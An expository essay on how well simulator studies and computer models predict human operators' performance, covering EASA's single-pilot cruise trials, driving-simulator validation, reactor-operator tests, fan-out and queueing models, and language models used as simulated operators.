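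The returning captains rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the pilots who had stayed rated theirs, with medians of 49.6 and 39.0 on a scale from 4 to 70. Niedermeier and Buch take this as a sign that the captains caught up quickly, but concede that the ratings are not entirely meaningful. A more likely reason is that the questionnaire subtracts the demands of the situation from the score, so someone who is supposed to sit and watch tends to score higher. In the other scenario, the captains' median fell from 46.9 to 38.6 once they were back on duty, although by then they had had longer to study the problem. Buch had originally planned to assess awareness with video debriefings, because self-ratings are not very sensitive.

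One flying pilot decided on his own to divert to Lisbon because he had missed the notice that it was closed. He noticed the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain, and they went to Faro instead, losing a few minutes. The error proves that an experienced pilot can miss such a notice when alone, but it gives almost no indication of how often this happens, since one case in nine is compatible with any rate between 0.3 and 48 per cent. According to the study's table of decisions, the captain of another crew also chose Lisbon at first because he had missed the notice, while both pilots were in the cockpit.

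### Two hydraulic failures

The second scenario was a flight from Munich to San Francisco. One hydraulic system overheated about ten minutes into the solo period, and all nine flying pilots called the captain back, as their instructions required. When the captain sat down, the researchers made a second system fail, which left the aircraft dependent on its electrical backup.

All nine flying pilots worked through the emergency checklists alone and switched off the correct pumps. This was much harder work than the medical case. The median rating for mental demand before the captain resumed duty was 7.9. Four pilots rated it 8 or more, including two who gave the maximum, while two others rated it zero. Seconds after the first failure, one pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another alarm. He attributed the mistake to workload. In six crews, the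 captain again started helping too early.

Three crews left the engines' thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft after touchdown, out of their landing calculations, although the reversers still worked. This increased the runway length they required so much that only London had a long enough runway. London was about an hour further away, and the crews had a red message to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch report that all three crews chose London, but their table shows only two. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had forgotten the reversers or wanted the extra margin.

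Across both scenarios, the flying pilot made a first choice of airport without waiting for the captain in eight of the 18 runs, and the crew later changed that choice in four of those eight. The changes would be good evidence for the value of a second pilot if they all improved the plan, but it is not clear that they did. Niedermeier and Buch describe them as corrections, yet two of the four were changes to London, a decision they question elsewhere.

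These results can't be compared with how two pilots would have performed, because every crew flew both scenarios with a resting captain. Buch had originally planned for each of ten crews to fly one scenario with a solo period and the other with two pilots throughout, to test the hypothesis that solo flying harms workload, awareness, error rates and decisions. That would have put about five crews on each side of the comparison, enough to reveal only a very large difference. If three of the ten crews made a serious error by chance, all three would fall on the same side one time in six.

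### Five crews and real sleep

The project's other simulator study did include sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, wanted ten crews to visit twice. After ten months of recruiting they had five crews, and each came once, so they dropped the planned statistical test. The pilots arrived at three in the morning and were not paid. Fischer and colleagues add that the subject is politically sensitive among pilots, so the volunteers may not have been typical.

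Three crews had their rest period interrupted after 67 minutes by news of an airport closure, and an engine fire followed three minutes later. The other two crews completed a rest period of two and a half hours and faced the same fire about 40 minutes afterwards. The interrupted crews released the first fire extinguisher after 1.2 minutes on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain, who was the flying pilot in this study, had to do both jobs. The captain still got through the checklist, so speed alone makes waking a pilot early look more successful than it was.

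The pilot who stays awake may be the bigger concern. Four of the five flying pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. They had been up since the early hours and could not have the coffee or food they normally would. No crew flew the same route with both pilots on duty, so the study cannot separate the effects of being alone from the effects of a short night's sleep.

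### How the regulator reached its conclusion

Niedermeier and Buch state repeatedly that nine crews are too few to support a statistical claim and that they aimed to identify hazards. The overall finding came from Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), which used the simulator results as one input among several. Zon and Roelen went through about 25 events that can occur in cruise, such as a fuel leak or an engine failure, and asked what the second pilot contributes in each and whether anything could replace that contribution.

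Much of Zon and Roelen's case does not depend on test participants. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people stay capable of useful action for 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask. Healthy pilots go to the toilet every two hours or so, but the solo period lasts up to two and a half hours. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no device that could match a colleague's judgement and no general substitute for pilots checking each other's actions.

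They concluded that equivalent safety could not currently be demonstrated. EASA adopted the finding but noted that it took today's cockpits as the reference and held "within the limits of the research". The burden of proof lay with the new arrangement, and the simulator studies and the rest of the analysis found specific gaps that nobody had shown how to close. Nobody inferred from the nine crews that solo cruising is dangerous.

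### Is unproven safety a sign of danger?

The test did not demonstrate equivalent safety, but nine flawless crews would not have demonstrated it either, so we learn little about the actual risk from that result. We learn more from the particular failures: a pilot too groggy to help and an overlooked airport closure show how a flight could go wrong, though we don't know how often such failures would happen.

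There is some direct evidence that a second pilot saves lives. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. In scheduled airline service, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases. The comparison is uneven because the aircraft differed and a lone pilot who recovers in time may never appear in accident records. The single pilots also had nobody else to call, whereas a resting captain can be woken, provided that something detects the problem and keeps the aircraft stable until the captain is ready.

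Manufacturers can fairly object that the research did not test their proposal, which combines solo cruising with new procedures, training and equipment, including systems that monitor the pilot. Buch planned the simulator experiments to show what happens without such aids. But Zon and Roelen could not assess the equipment because the manufacturers had not given them the details. Manufacturers can also cite current rules, which let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Zon and Roelen accept that being woken unexpectedly from such a nap poses a similar risk, but the proposed solo period is more than three times as long.

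Pilots' associations, including the European Cockpit Association, oppose the plan. They regard two rested, alert pilots at the controls as a basic protection and suspect that airlines mainly want to cut crew costs. Pilots have jobs at stake, just as manufacturers have aircraft to sell, and the participants in both studies knew which arrangement they were trying out, so the participants' opinions of it deserve less weight than what they did. Still, a short simulator session cannot reproduce some of the things pilots worry about, such as a junior pilot's reluctance to wake the captain for what may turn out to be nothing.

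The conclusion surprised few people. Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA's safety plan of January 2025 had already called for changes to the cockpit first. Niedermeier and Buch recommend that future studies include real rest and more ambiguous faults, and their employer, the German Aerospace Center, plans further research on sleep inertia. Fischer and colleagues suggest paying participants and adding crews that have two pilots throughout.

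EASA now wants to develop and evaluate the new cockpit technology on ordinary two-pilot flights. This avoids the shortage of participants, since a drowsiness monitor can run on thousands of flights while a colleague sits next to the pilot. In a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing subtle impairment in a colleague, probably including fatigue, about twice per thousand flight hours, so the monitor would soon have plenty of cases to detect. For sudden medical collapse, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite a much lower rate of 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours, or about one in 22 million. The nine A350 crews flew solo for roughly six and a half hours in total, and even a large fleet would take years to record enough real collapses to judge the monitor.

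## Do simulator results hold in real operation?

Testing more participants makes a simulator result more precise, but it doesn't correct for any difference between how people behave in a simulator and how they behave at work.

### Equipment, behaviour and state of mind

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the real work. Physical fidelity concerns the equipment, such as whether the seat, screens and controls look and feel real. Functional fidelity concerns how the system behaves. For example, a simulated plant should respond to a command with the same delays and alarms as the real plant. Psychological fidelity concerns the operator's state of mind, including boredom, tiredness and fear of doing harm.

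Even in a realistic simulator, people may take risks they would avoid in real operation, because they are in no danger. The US Air Force Academy built a flight simulator with a stick and throttle like those of the F-35 fighter, three 72-inch screens and a cockpit display. The pilot leads three autonomous aircraft against missile sites. In an early trial, eight cadets flew too low, attacked the sites recklessly and performed manoeuvres that the mission didn't require. They also relied on themselves more than on their teammates. The researchers attributed this behaviour to the lack of real consequences. A study of trust using this simulator could have mistaken the cadets' self-reliance for distrust of autonomous aircraft. Later trials reduced the risk-taking by giving pilots more to do, including holding an altitude, keeping to a speed limit and dealing with enemy aircraft.

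The A350 tests for EASA had a similar weakness. The cockpit was a certified replica, but the captain had been in a coffee bar, not in bed, before returning to it.

### What validation studies have found

To validate a simulator, researchers compare what people do in it with what they do in reality. The simulator has absolute validity for a measure if the values match, and relative validity if only the direction or order of the differences between conditions matches. If drivers slow down by 10 km/h for a narrow lane in the simulator and by 6 km/h on the road, the simulator has relative validity for that effect.

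*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, by Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, covers 44 direct comparisons of simulated and real driving. About half of the studies found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither. More elaborate simulators were not reliably more valid. Even the favourable results may overstate simulators' validity, because researchers often infer absolute validity from the absence of a significant difference, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

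A simulator can also be valid for one measure and not for another. One study compared camera recordings of traffic in a real tunnel with the driving of 15 car drivers and 20 professional truck drivers in a simulated copy. The car drivers' speeds matched those in the real tunnel, but their lane position showed only relative validity. The truck drivers' lane position matched, but their speeds were always lower than in the real tunnel. A manufacturer that calls its simulator "validated" therefore has to specify the task and the measure.

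A simulator may accurately predict how a group will perform but not how each individual will. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, thirty experienced drivers used two simulators and took a road test with an expert assessor. Results from the two simulators were largely consistent, and harder scenarios had the expected effects in both. But the drivers' simulator results were only weakly related to the errors the assessor recorded on the road. Such a simulator may be good enough to compare two displays, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular operator is fit to work alone.

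### Takeovers in the simulator and on the road

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 drivers on English motorways. The simulator was a complete Jaguar body facing a wide projected road. The road drivers used a Tesla whose Autopilot steered and kept the distance to the car ahead. In both settings, a recorded voice asked drivers to take control or hand it back every 30 to 45 seconds, and they could wait until they thought it was safe.

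| Time in seconds | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control from the car: median | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Taking control from the car: slowest | 25.75 | 15.41 |
| Handing control to the car: median | 4.20 | 3.18 |
| Handing control to the car: slowest | 23.88 | 25.16 |

Drivers in the simulator typically took about one and a half seconds longer to resume control. Average workload ratings did not differ significantly, but with so few participants, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

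Eriksson and colleagues nevertheless claim strong relative validity, because the two sets of takeover times correlated at 0.97. They calculated this after sorting each set from fastest to slowest, which almost guarantees a high figure. The heights of twelve people and the prices of twelve houses would also correlate strongly if both lists were in ascending order. The result does show that the times have a similar distribution in both settings, with most bunched together and a few very long, but not that a change which slows drivers in the simulator would slow them on the road. The table lets us check only one difference between conditions. Taking control took longer than handing it over in the simulator, but a tenth of a second less on the road. The road difference is too small to be strong evidence against the simulator, but it doesn't support the simulator either.

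It is also unclear why the road drivers were faster. They could take control by braking, steering or pushing a lever beside the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen. The road drivers had also received extra training and were used to driver assistance. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge these differences but think the setting explains most of the gap, because earlier comparisons of other in-car tasks found differences of similar size. That is plausible, but the evidence would be stronger if both groups had used the same controls.

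Comparisons that use larger collections of data have the same problem, because the drivers differ as well as the setting. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded, compared with the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found in mostly simulated studies. Manufacturers' records come largely from professional test drivers, who are paid to watch the road. Google, for instance, reported 0.84 seconds for its own test drivers.

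The gap between simulator and real driving looks smaller when both groups are professional drivers. *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving* (Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth, 2020) studied truck drivers on a test track in a truck that steered itself at about 90 km/h. In the most dangerous situation, the truck suddenly swerved and a red warning appeared. Drivers reacted in 0.81 seconds on average, and reaction times across all the situations were under 2.4 seconds. In an earlier simulator study of truck takeovers, nearly all of the 755 reactions came within 2.82 seconds. The speed of the first reaction seems to have carried over from the simulator to the test track, but we don't know whether steering quality did, because the test truck could not record its position precisely enough.

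Simulator studies had found that people drive worse just after taking over from automation, starting to steer later and then swerving harder. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a track, where 17 drivers steered through a narrow lane of cones after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automated driving, and also after driving manually. They accelerated harder after automation, as in the simulators, but the effect was smaller. Peak accelerations were 1.2 to 1.3 times those in manual driving, compared with 1.7 times in one simulator study and two to three times in another. The drivers did not start steering later after automation.

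The simulator may have exaggerated the danger, as Pipkorn and colleagues suspect, but their track test was also easier. Their drivers heard the takeover request five to seven seconds before they could see the cones, while the simulator drivers got the request and the obstacle together. The track drivers also drove more slowly and had already practised on the cones. Pipkorn and colleagues recommend running the same procedure in the simulator and on the track.

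Direct comparisons are scarce partly because researchers need a vehicle they can lawfully let a volunteer use. Cars that steer while the driver watches the road are on sale. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found 19 road experiments and 22 simulator experiments on these cars. They found only one road experiment that compared cars that let the driver look away with manual driving.

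Engineers have studied the gap between simulation and real operation much more closely for machines than for people. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of how simulated tests of automated driving differ from real ones. They divided each test set-up into six parts, from the road and other traffic to the sensors and brakes, but did not include the person supervising the vehicle. Mai, Julius and Mishra (2025), in *Performance measures and sim-to-real gap assessment*, propose measures for people and machines working together, but so far they have only a plan and no results.

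Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence if it hides failures that would happen in reality, and false alarms if it produces failures that wouldn't. Both can also happen in tests of human operators. Drivers look slower than they are if the simulator's touch screen is awkward, and faster if they are waiting for the fault.

### Alert, unhurt and soon finished

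Participants in an experiment expect something to happen. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of takeover requests, acknowledges that some participants could roughly predict the next request, and that drivers on real roads might therefore react more slowly. Eriksson and colleagues found faster reactions on the road, but their road drivers received a request at least every 45 seconds or so, which made them as alert as the people in the simulator. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how quickly a driver would react after two hours without a request. So there is no standard correction for converting simulator reaction times to road reaction times.

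Participants still expect something to happen when the test moves out of the simulator. Lotz and colleagues compared warnings that drivers could foresee, which came at the end of each straight, with warnings that came without an obvious reason. Reaction times did not differ significantly. Expectation may not matter much for professional drivers, but these drivers had also learned beforehand that a warning could come at any moment, so they were probably all alert throughout.

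Sessions also end before attention has had time to fade. Pipkorn and colleagues found little difference between 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation, as did an earlier study of similar periods. Two other studies tested longer periods, one comparing 10 minutes with an hour and the other 25 minutes with 50. After the longer periods, drivers swerved harder and crashed or lost control more often. The four studies differed in other ways, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring.

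A crash in a simulator can't hurt the driver. *Your Interface, Your Control* argues that its participants took the task seriously because they reacted quickly, but people also react quickly in video games. Real danger changes behaviour, at least at first. In an Air Force Academy study, people sitting in a Tesla that parked itself intervened in more than half of the first trials and much less often later. A brief test in a real car would have missed this later reliance on the system.

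Simulators also make some people ill because their eyes detect motion that their inner ears don't. Participants who become nauseous usually drop out, which biases the result if they differ from those who stay. Suppose 40 people start a takeover test and eight drop out. The remaining 32 average three seconds, and the eight would have averaged five. The published average is then 3.0 seconds, although the average for all 40 would have been 3.4. Testers should at least report how many people left and how old they were.

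### Students in place of operators

Licensed reactor operators are hard to recruit, so nuclear researchers often use students. They simplify the tasks and train the students so that, ideally, the work is about as demanding for students as real work is for professionals. The NRC has added formerly licensed operators and other nuclear experts to its experiments, partly to fill the gap between students and working crews.

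Idaho National Laboratory compared students, experts and licensed operators while developing a system that sends some of a reactor's heat to a hydrogen plant. Twelve students and six experts, some of them former operators, worked alone with a simplified simulator on a single 32-inch screen. They started and stopped the heat supply, once by hand and once with automatic control. Six months later, two licensed operators worked as a crew in a full-scale simulated control room, with automatic control only. All the participants filled in the NASA-TLX, which the laboratory scored without weights.

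The students reported low workload throughout, below 10 out of 100. The licensed operators reported medium workload, between 10 and 29, and so did the experts in every condition except starting the supply automatically. The laboratory had expected the groups to report equivalent workload and considered this partly confirmed, because experts and operators were in the same band. That conclusion is generous, because the operators had two days of preparation, a better simulator, and screens that the designers had improved after the earlier tests. With only two operators, nobody can tell which of these differences affected the scores.

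The comparison between students and experts is more useful, because both groups used the same simulator. The students' scores were lower, but in both groups automation reduced workload when they stopped the heat supply and increased it when they started the supply. The students had relative validity in that limited sense.

However, the two groups struggled for different reasons. The students had learned the manual steps from a video, and the automatic mode seems to have confused them because it didn't match those steps. The experts understood the process but complained that the screen didn't show what the automation was doing. A designer who had tested only students might have rewritten the training and left the screen as it was. After the laboratory improved the screen, the licensed operators reported much less frustration, although their larger displays may also have helped.

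### A hidden person plays the machine

Researchers can put people in real traffic with an autonomous system that doesn't exist yet by having a hidden person play its part. This is called the Wizard of Oz method, after the character who turns out to be a man working levers behind a curtain.

In Pipkorn and colleagues' car, the hidden driver steered from the middle of the back seat with a second steering wheel. Participants believed that the car was driving itself and that the person behind them was there for safety. They sat in the normal driver's seat, played a game on a tablet, and drove the car themselves after taking over. The test exposed a fault that a simulator with simpler controls might have missed. Drivers had to hold two buttons for 0.6 seconds to switch the automation off. After the longer automated period, four of the 17 failed at the first attempt, probably because they clicked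 the buttons instead of holding them.

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, used the method in Dutch traffic jams. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a Renault behind a wooden board, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and a live video of the road. A hired driver in front imitated an automated system, and an experimenter with a hidden keyboard sent the takeover requests. The assessors pressed two buttons to signal that they were taking over, but the hired driver kept driving. This is safe enough for public roads and shows when people want to take over, but not how well they would then have driven.

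The assessors stayed watchful even though the imitated system was a type that lets drivers look away. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that using such systems safely requires active monitoring. The assessors may well be right to watch, but they had been told to monitor the system and say aloud what they noticed, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what an ordinary owner would do in the same traffic jam.

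The hidden person is also a source of error. A skilled driver anticipates problems and responds smoothly. Unless the driver rehearses mistakes that software may make, such as braking for a shadow, participants learn to trust a machine that is better, or at least more human, than the one they will eventually buy. Experimenters also differ from one another. In the Dutch study, one experimenter often sent gentle requests, while three others more often let a situation get worse, for example by allowing a large gap to open ahead. Those three experimenters' participants frequently took over without being asked. Some of the 43 unprompted takeovers may therefore reflect which experimenter ran the session.

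### What a simulator is good enough for

Many dangerous failures can be tested only in a simulator. One of NuScale's scenarios ended with a damaged reactor core whatever the crew did, and no regulator would allow that in a real plant. Some driving failures can be tested on a track, but only if engineers can make the collisions harmless. In Swedish track trials with a hidden driver, a notable number of people hit an obstacle after a period of highly reliable assisted driving. A simulator also presents the same fault to every participant at the same moment, which never happens in real traffic.

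Relative validity is enough for designers choosing between two displays, provided that the simulator's errors affect both about equally. If operators respond in 4.5 seconds with one display and 5.5 with the other, the first is the better choice even if both times would be a second shorter in real work. But the ranking could reverse if the errors affect one design more than the other. For example, when a vibrating seat is compared with a warning sound, drivers in a stationary simulator notice the vibration at once, but on a rough road they may not.

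Regulators usually need absolute values, because they have to decide how many seconds or how many operators are enough. Simulator results can still be enough for such a decision if the margin is large. NuScale's crews took at most 15 minutes to add water to a failing unit, and the limit was 42. Real crews would have to take almost three times as long to miss it, a much larger error than any of the road comparisons suggest. A driver who has to take over within a few seconds has no such margin. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, simulator and motorway times differed by one and a half seconds, about half the typical motorway time, so a warning time based on simulator results alone could be badly wrong.

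## Can a computer model stand in for the operator?

A laboratory can't test every combination of vehicle count and display, and simulator trials need human participants. A computer model of the operator can run thousands of shifts overnight without them. But its results depend on the modeller's assumptions about the operator, so they are useful only if those assumptions hold for real people.

### How many vehicles can one person handle?

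The simplest model is one line of arithmetic. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it going again:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

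If a delivery vehicle runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1, or six vehicles. While the operator helps one vehicle, the other five keep driving. Helping all six takes 12 minutes, and by then the first vehicle needs help again. No vehicle waits and the operator is never idle, so six is the limit even when the requests for help are perfectly staggered.

Neglect time and interaction time both depend partly on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time even though the robot is the same. Interaction takes longer when there are more robots, because the operator has to choose one and work out its situation. They thought this reorientation probably limits fan-out more than anything else. A company that times the help given to a single vehicle and uses the result in the formula will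 therefore overestimate fan-out.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or has lost track and hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each delay lasts one minute, the example becomes 10 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) + 1, or 3.5, which means three whole vehicles.

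In an experiment to measure these delays, 12 people each supervised four simulated military aircraft. The aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds for the operator to notice a problem. Including these delays cut the operator's estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how the computer helped. The reduction was still 36 per cent with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

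One computer aid highlighted periods that looked too busy and suggested changes to the schedule, but some operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. The formula could not have predicted this, although it can include the delay once someone has measured it. The measurements are rough because only three people used each version, and an operator who was thinking about a problem without touching the controls counted as unaware of it. The experiment always used four aircraft, so it shows how much time people lost with that number but not whether the estimated capacities were right.

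More recent work has tested the estimates directly. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes, an operator who checks it every five wastes attention, while one who leaves it for fifteen lets it stand idle for five. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which the new model was more accurate. Operators could handle larger teams when they commanded robots in groups, but they could see and direct individual robots less well.

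### When requests arrive at random

Real vehicles don't take turns to need help. A queueing model allows for this by treating the operator like a lone mechanic who looks after several machines. Suppose each vehicle runs for a random time that averages 10 minutes, and each request takes a random time that averages 2. Both follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. The operator takes requests in order of arrival. For six vehicles, the calculation goes as follows:

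1. Give the situation in which no vehicle needs help a weight of 1. For each additional vehicle that needs help, multiply the previous weight by 0.2 (2 minutes divided by 10) and by the number of vehicles that were still running. This gives 1, 1.2, 1.2, 0.96, 0.58, 0.23 and 0.05, which add up to 5.21.
2. The operator is idle for 1 ÷ 5.21, or 19 per cent of the time, and busy for the other 81 per cent.
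3. An operator who is busy 81 per cent of the time and needs 2 minutes per request completes 0.405 requests a minute. Shared among six vehicles, that is one request per vehicle every 14.8 minutes.
4. The vehicle runs for 10 of those minutes and receives help for 2, so it waits for the remaining 2.8.

The same steps give the results for smaller fleets:

| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
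|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 45 seconds | 4% |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 8% |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes | 13% |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 21% |

With six vehicles, the operator is idle for almost a fifth of the time, yet one request in five waits more than five minutes because requests bunch together. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the limit would be four vehicles. But the standard depends on what counts as busy. Wang and Kosowski (2019), in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*, a review for the Australian military, note that such counts leave out time spent monitoring. An operator counted as 47 per cent busy may therefore be watching screens for the rest of the shift.

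Small errors in the model's inputs can change its results a lot. If the operator needs an extra minute per request to work out what is happening, the average wait with six vehicles rises from 2.8 to 6.4 minutes. The model also treats vehicle failures as independent, but a flooded road or a lost data link can stop all six at once. The model leaves out the operator's wrong answers, fatigue and missed requests.

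A single-operator model can also overestimate waits at companies whose remote staff share requests. If ten operators share 60 vehicles, still six per person, the average wait falls to about 50 seconds because whoever is free takes the next request. The operators are then busy 93 per cent of the time, and they often handle vehicles they haven't been following, so each request may take longer than it does in the model.

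### Simulating the job task by task

A queueing model treats all requests as the same kind of work. Discrete-event simulation can represent a more varied job as a series of events, such as alarms or radio calls, that each start a task. In a task-network model, the analyst diagrams the tasks, specifies what triggers each one and how long it takes, and rates its demands on sight, hearing, thought, speech and movement. When tasks overlap, the program combines their demands into a workload score for each moment.

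The US Army models operators with a program called the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT). Rowan's 2023 dissertation, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, compared IMPRINT models with 120 people in three studies of 40 each. The participants, mostly mid-career officers, used a NASA program that simulates parts of flying. They kept a target centred with a joystick, watched gauges, answered radio calls and managed fuel. In the third study, each person worked for 20 minutes, divided into quiet and busy segments with manual or automatic tracking. Every minute, they rated their workload as a percentage of the most they could handle.

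The models correctly predicted that workload would be lower in quiet segments and with automatic tracking, but not the size of either effect. In the version based on ratings by three experienced users, automation lowered average workload by 23 points, while the busier pace raised it by only about 5. In participants' ratings, the changes were 13 points for automation and 10 for pace. The two scales use different units, but the proportions can be compared. Automation had more than four times the effect of pace in the model, but only about a third more in participants' ratings. A designer who relied on the model would overestimate the benefit of automating the tracking and underestimate the workload from a busy radio.

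In the model, workload was also assumed to change as soon as the tracking mode did. But participants' pupils were wider in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before, and Rowan concluded that a switch can raise workload for up to half a minute. The increase may be shorter, because the difference also appeared in the first 5 and 15 seconds, and a brief initial reaction could raise the 30-second average. A tone announced each switch, so some of the widening may have been a reaction to the sound. Workload ratings were collected only once a minute, too rarely to track changes within those 30 seconds.

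Rowan then added a "state transition" task to the model, which raised the predicted average workload by one or two points. The correction is sensible, but Rowan based it on the third study's results and did not test it on new participants. Fifteen people in that study also did not immediately notice that tracking had become automatic, despite several signals and extra training. This finding is harder to build into the model, which was built on the assumption that the operator always knows which mode the system is in.

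Cognitive models simulate in more detail how a person carries out a task. The best known, ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), has separate parts for seeing, remembering and moving the hands. It applies one small rule at a time, such as clicking on a light that has turned red, and its memories fade when they go unused. It can therefore predict that an operator who returns to a vehicle after several minutes will have to look up its destination again. Rowan suggests linking such a model, which would simulate the operator's decisions, to IMPRINT, which would calculate the workload. But someone has to write the rules, usually by describing how a competent operator does the job, so the simulated operator is unlikely to misread the screen in a way that nobody anticipated.

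### Workload ratings from a language model

Large language models seem to avoid this problem, because nobody has to write the rules. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, tested whether a model could predict people's answers to the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. They recruited 162 people, 54 for each of three office tasks: writing an email from an attached document, shopping on a website, and solving a mystery with a chatbot. Everyone did an ordinary version, a more complex version and a badly presented version of their task. On the complex shopping site, for example, single items had sold out and customers had to buy a bundle. On the badly presented site, product names appeared only when the cursor passed over them.

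The researchers had an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro produce the same number of ratings. Its predictions were closest to people's when they told it to answer as a human and had it carry out the task first. These are the average scores for that set-up, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Rated by | Ordinary | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
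| Email | Agent | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Shopping | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Shopping | Agent | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot | Agent | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agent rated both harder versions as more demanding than the ordinary one in every task, as people did. But in two of the three tasks, it ranked the two harder versions in the opposite order from people. This is clearly an error for the website, where people found bad presentation much more demanding than complexity. For the email, people's ratings of the two versions were too close to be sure of the order. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 also reversed the order for the email.

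Kuo and colleagues nevertheless report correlations of up to 0.83 between the agent's scores and people's. For each task, they calculated the correlation from 54 pairs of averages, one for each of the six questionnaire scales in each of nine scenarios. Such a correlation can be high even if the agent's scores don't show which version is harder. Suppose people rate mental demand at 60 for one design and 70 for another, and physical demand at 5 for both. A model that predicts 70 and 60 for mental demand and 5 for physical demand ranks the designs in the wrong order, but its correlation with people's ratings is 0.97, mostly because both sets of ratings are much higher for mental demand than for physical demand.

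Averaging also hides differences between people. For the ordinary email task, scores varied about 14 times as much among people as among the agent's runs. A safety test has to find the operators who struggle most, and 54 nearly identical simulated operators can't represent them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares language models with participants in operations-management experiments, describes the same weakness in its title.

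Researchers can adjust the agent's scores to match human levels only if they have human ratings, and raising or stretching all the scores for a task does not change their order. The agent also ranked the three tasks wrongly, giving its highest score to the ordinary shopping task, which people scored by far the lowest.

We can learn little about control rooms from office tasks, because the participants always had something to do and nothing dangerous could happen. A control room supervisor may wait for hours and then face several alarms at once, and a language model doesn't get bored or tired while it waits. The study shows that an agent can notice some kinds of bad design, such as clutter in a document, which could also occur on a control room screen, but not that it can predict the workload of a night shift. It is more important to know which faults people will miss, and even perfect predictions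 of the workload ratings wouldn't settle that, because the ratings are only weakly related to missed faults.

### Simulated operators that answer questions

A language model can also play the operator in a conversation. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied planning software that has to ask a person for missing facts, such as that one driver must be back by ten o'clock. The study compared a simulated operator with 19 real people in 79 sessions. After the software proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of the simulated operator's.

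A company that tested its software only with the simulated operator would therefore overestimate how much help the software gets after a mistake. However, the simulation made the software's first plan look worse, with 49 per cent of cases unworkable compared with 33 per cent with people. For the final plan, the figures were 6 and 8 per cent. Tang and colleagues then used the human sessions to build a second simulated operator that behaved more like the participants. This makes repeated tests cheaper, but it requires sessions with real people first and works only for similar conversations.

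*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) applies the idea to nuclear control rooms. It uses several language models to play the members of a crew and checks the results against the record of past accidents. Agreement with that record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' training text may have included accounts of well-known accidents. A better check would be to predict how crews will perform in a simulator scenario that no one has run yet.

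### What a model is good for

Models are more useful for rejecting an arrangement than for approving one. With the times in the earlier example, one operator looking after 12 vehicles would need 24 minutes to help each vehicle once, but every vehicle needs help again after 10 minutes. Even a flawless operator could not keep up, so there is no need to test the arrangement with people. If the arithmetic does work out, this shows only that the job might be possible.

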